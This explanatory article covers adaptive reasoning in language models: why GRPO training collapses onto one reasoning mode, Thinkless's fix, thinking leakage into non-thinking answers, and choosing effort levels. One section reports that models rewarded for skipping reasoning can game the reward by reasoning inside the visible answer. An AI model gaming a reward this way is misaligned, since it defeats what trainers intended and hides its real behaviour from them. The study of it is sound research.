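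With ordinary GRPO, the model almost stopped choosing long responses. Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses in each update were long. Fang and colleagues blame the division by response length, which gives the mode token, the one that selects a long or short response, less weight in longer responses. It gets 1/8,001 of the weight in a long response with 8,000 answer tokens, and 1/501, about sixteen times as much, in a short response with 500.

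Eight invented responses to one question show how this can lead to the wrong choice. For simplicity, a correct answer earns 1 point whether it is long or short, so the mean reward is 0.25.

| Responses | Tokens each | Advantage | GRPO's total push on the mode token | Push with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 short, right | 400 | +0.75 | +0.00375 | +1.50 |
| 2 short, wrong | 1,000 | −1.25 | −0.00250 | −2.50 |
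| 3 long, right | 5,000 | +0.75 | +0.00045 | +2.25 |
| 1 long, wrong | 15,000 | −1.25 | −0.00008 | −1.25 |

The long mode succeeds three times out of four and the short mode two out of four. But GRPO's updates add up to +0.00125 for the short mode and +0.00037 for the long mode, so training shifts toward the short mode. If the responses were weighted equally, the totals would be −1 for the short mode and +1 for the long mode, and training would shift toward the long mode.

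The small weight on long responses isn't enough to cause this mistake by itself. If length didn't vary within the short mode or within the long mode, GRPO would still favor the more successful mode. The mistake arises because wrong answers within each mode are longer than right ones, which triggers the flaw Liu and colleagues found in GRPO's loss.

Thinkless gives the mode token its own term:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{i,0}+\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathcal L_{i,t}$$

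Here $\mathcal L_{i,0}$ is the usual clipped term for the mode token of response $i$, and the sum covers the response's $T_i$ answer tokens. With $\alpha=1/1{,}000$, the mode token has the same weight in every response. This weight is less than GRPO gives the token in a 500-token response, so equal weighting across responses seems to matter more than extra weight. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 made the model settle on a mode before its short answers had time to improve.

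The team compared Thinkless with the original reasoning model and with a router. The router was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged each question's difficulty and sent it to either a reasoning model or an ordinary one. The percentages in parentheses show how often each system used long reasoning.

| Test | Original model | Thinkless | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems | 83.5%, 1,919 tokens | 84.2%, 624 tokens (13%) | 85.9%, 563 tokens (2%) |
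| Minerva Algebra | 95.8%, 3,029 tokens | 94.6%, 1,144 tokens (26%) | 92.5%, 795 tokens (6%) |
| MATH-500 | 86.1%, 5,675 tokens | 81.8%, 2,555 tokens (52%) | 79.5%, 2,748 tokens (25%) |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0%, 18,063 tokens | 27.3%, 7,099 tokens (100%) | 16.7%, 9,296 tokens (47%) |

The router did well on the easy problems but badly on AIME, where it used long reasoning on fewer than half the problems, less often than a router that chose at random. AIME problems are brief and ask for a whole number, so they may look easier than they are. Thinkless always reasoned at length on AIME, perhaps because it had learned in training which kinds of problem it failed without reasoning. Its lead over the router may also come partly from better answers, since reinforcement learning trained those too. Because Thinkless never skipped reasoning on AIME, its whole saving there came from shorter chains of thought.

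### Why collapse keeps coming back

Collapse doesn't require a flawed loss. Let $p$ be the chance that the model chooses long reasoning, and let $R_L$ and $R_S$ be the average rewards for long and short responses. An unbiased update changes the log-odds of long reasoning in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\left(R_L-R_S\right)$$

If the model can't yet tell questions apart, whichever mode does better on average becomes more likely on every question. Once long reasoning is rare, it recovers slowly. When its probability $p$ is 0.01, the push is about 25 times weaker than at $p=0.5$, and 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no long response. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a mode with a small advantage is sampled more, reinforced more and eventually replaces the others.

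That method trains three modes with reinforcement learning alone. It keeps them all in use with a forced warm-up, a strict length cap for each mode and a penalty when their use becomes too unbalanced. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports a collapse in which the model stopped reasoning on any question, even complex ones, and gives the mode token a separate training signal, as Thinkless does. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) finds that on a mixture of tasks, the model can collapse into always reasoning if reasoning is rewarded often, or never reasoning if it is penalized strongly. Its remedy is to control the overall balance between the two modes and also compare them on each question.

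The second view is therefore partly right. Dividing by length can make a model choose the wrong mode, but removing the division isn't always enough to keep the model using both modes.

### Reasoning in the mode meant to do without it

When training rewards a model for skipping its reasoning, the model can also earn the reward by reasoning in the visible answer instead. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes this as a common form of cheating. A fixed cap on the length of non-thinking answers works against it on easy questions, but on hard ones the cap also penalizes legitimate answers that need more space. The paper's method therefore sets a separate cap for each question, based on the length of the final solution when the model reasons first. Models trained with AdaptThink showed only a little of this behavior. Among responses that skipped reasoning, the share containing words typical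 of reasoning, such as "wait", rose from 0.9% to 4.2% in the larger model and fell slightly in the smaller one.

Hybrid models can also keep reasoning with their reasoning mode off, even when nothing rewards them for it. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found 646 reflective words, such as "wait" and "hmm", in Qwen3-8B's answers to the MATH-500 problems with reasoning off. They found none in the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older, non-hybrid model. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens with reasoning off and 11,394 with it on.

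Those two models differ in many ways, so the team also trained its own models from the same base. A hybrid wrote much longer non-thinking answers than a model trained only on short answers, which is good evidence that the long examples caused the leak. The leak shrank when the team trained on long examples first and mixed in short ones later. With 140,000 examples, this order cut non-thinking answers to MATH-500 from 776 tokens to 586, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 64%. *TACLer* (2026) is more favorable to mixing the modes and argues that practice with long reasoning improves a model's short answers.

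Zhu, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (October 2026) that reinforcement learning can also cause the leak. They trained Qwen3-8B only in its non-thinking mode, rewarding correct answers. On 90 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, average response length from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflective words from 1.3 to 13.0 per response. The original model's thinking mode scored 74%.

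Zhu and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the model's existing thinking mode or from a new skill that merely resembled it. They found the small part of the model's internal activity that best separated the two modes, and reset it to the original model's values while the trained model was writing. This removed 75% of the improvement. When they tripled the changes that training had made to the weights, the model wrote the marker that closes a chain of thought in 51% of its responses, although it had never opened one. No multiple they tried raised accuracy above that of the original thinking mode.

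This strongly supports the idea that habits spread, in this case from one mode to another. It is also evidence against the idea that longer outputs always mean the model is learning to reason, since most of the gain came from an ability it already had. But the extra length wasn't wasted, because accuracy more than doubled. GRPO's division by length can't explain the growth, because this run averaged the loss over all tokens.

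### Choosing an effort level in advance

Models are not yet good at setting their own effort. When Sun and colleagues had models read a task and choose an effort level before starting, the choices gave no consistent advantage over random ones. AdaptThink and Thinkless suggest that models can do better with training, at least on mathematics problems like those they were trained on. The models Sun and colleagues tested had no such training, and the tasks included long jobs whose difficulty may only become clear after work begins.

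It worked better to start at the lowest effort level and retry at the highest only after a failed check. On command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 88.6% of the time this way, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest level, and it cost 17.4% less. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, and its cost fell by 30.5%. Four of the eight models also solved more tasks but cost more. On graduate-level science questions, the median saving over always using the highest level was 41.5%.

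Some of the gain comes from having a second attempt. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, two independent attempts at the same effort give it a 75% chance of solving it at least once. The method also needs a reliable way to check the first answer, such as a set of software tests. Without one, the user still has to guess how much reasoning to request.
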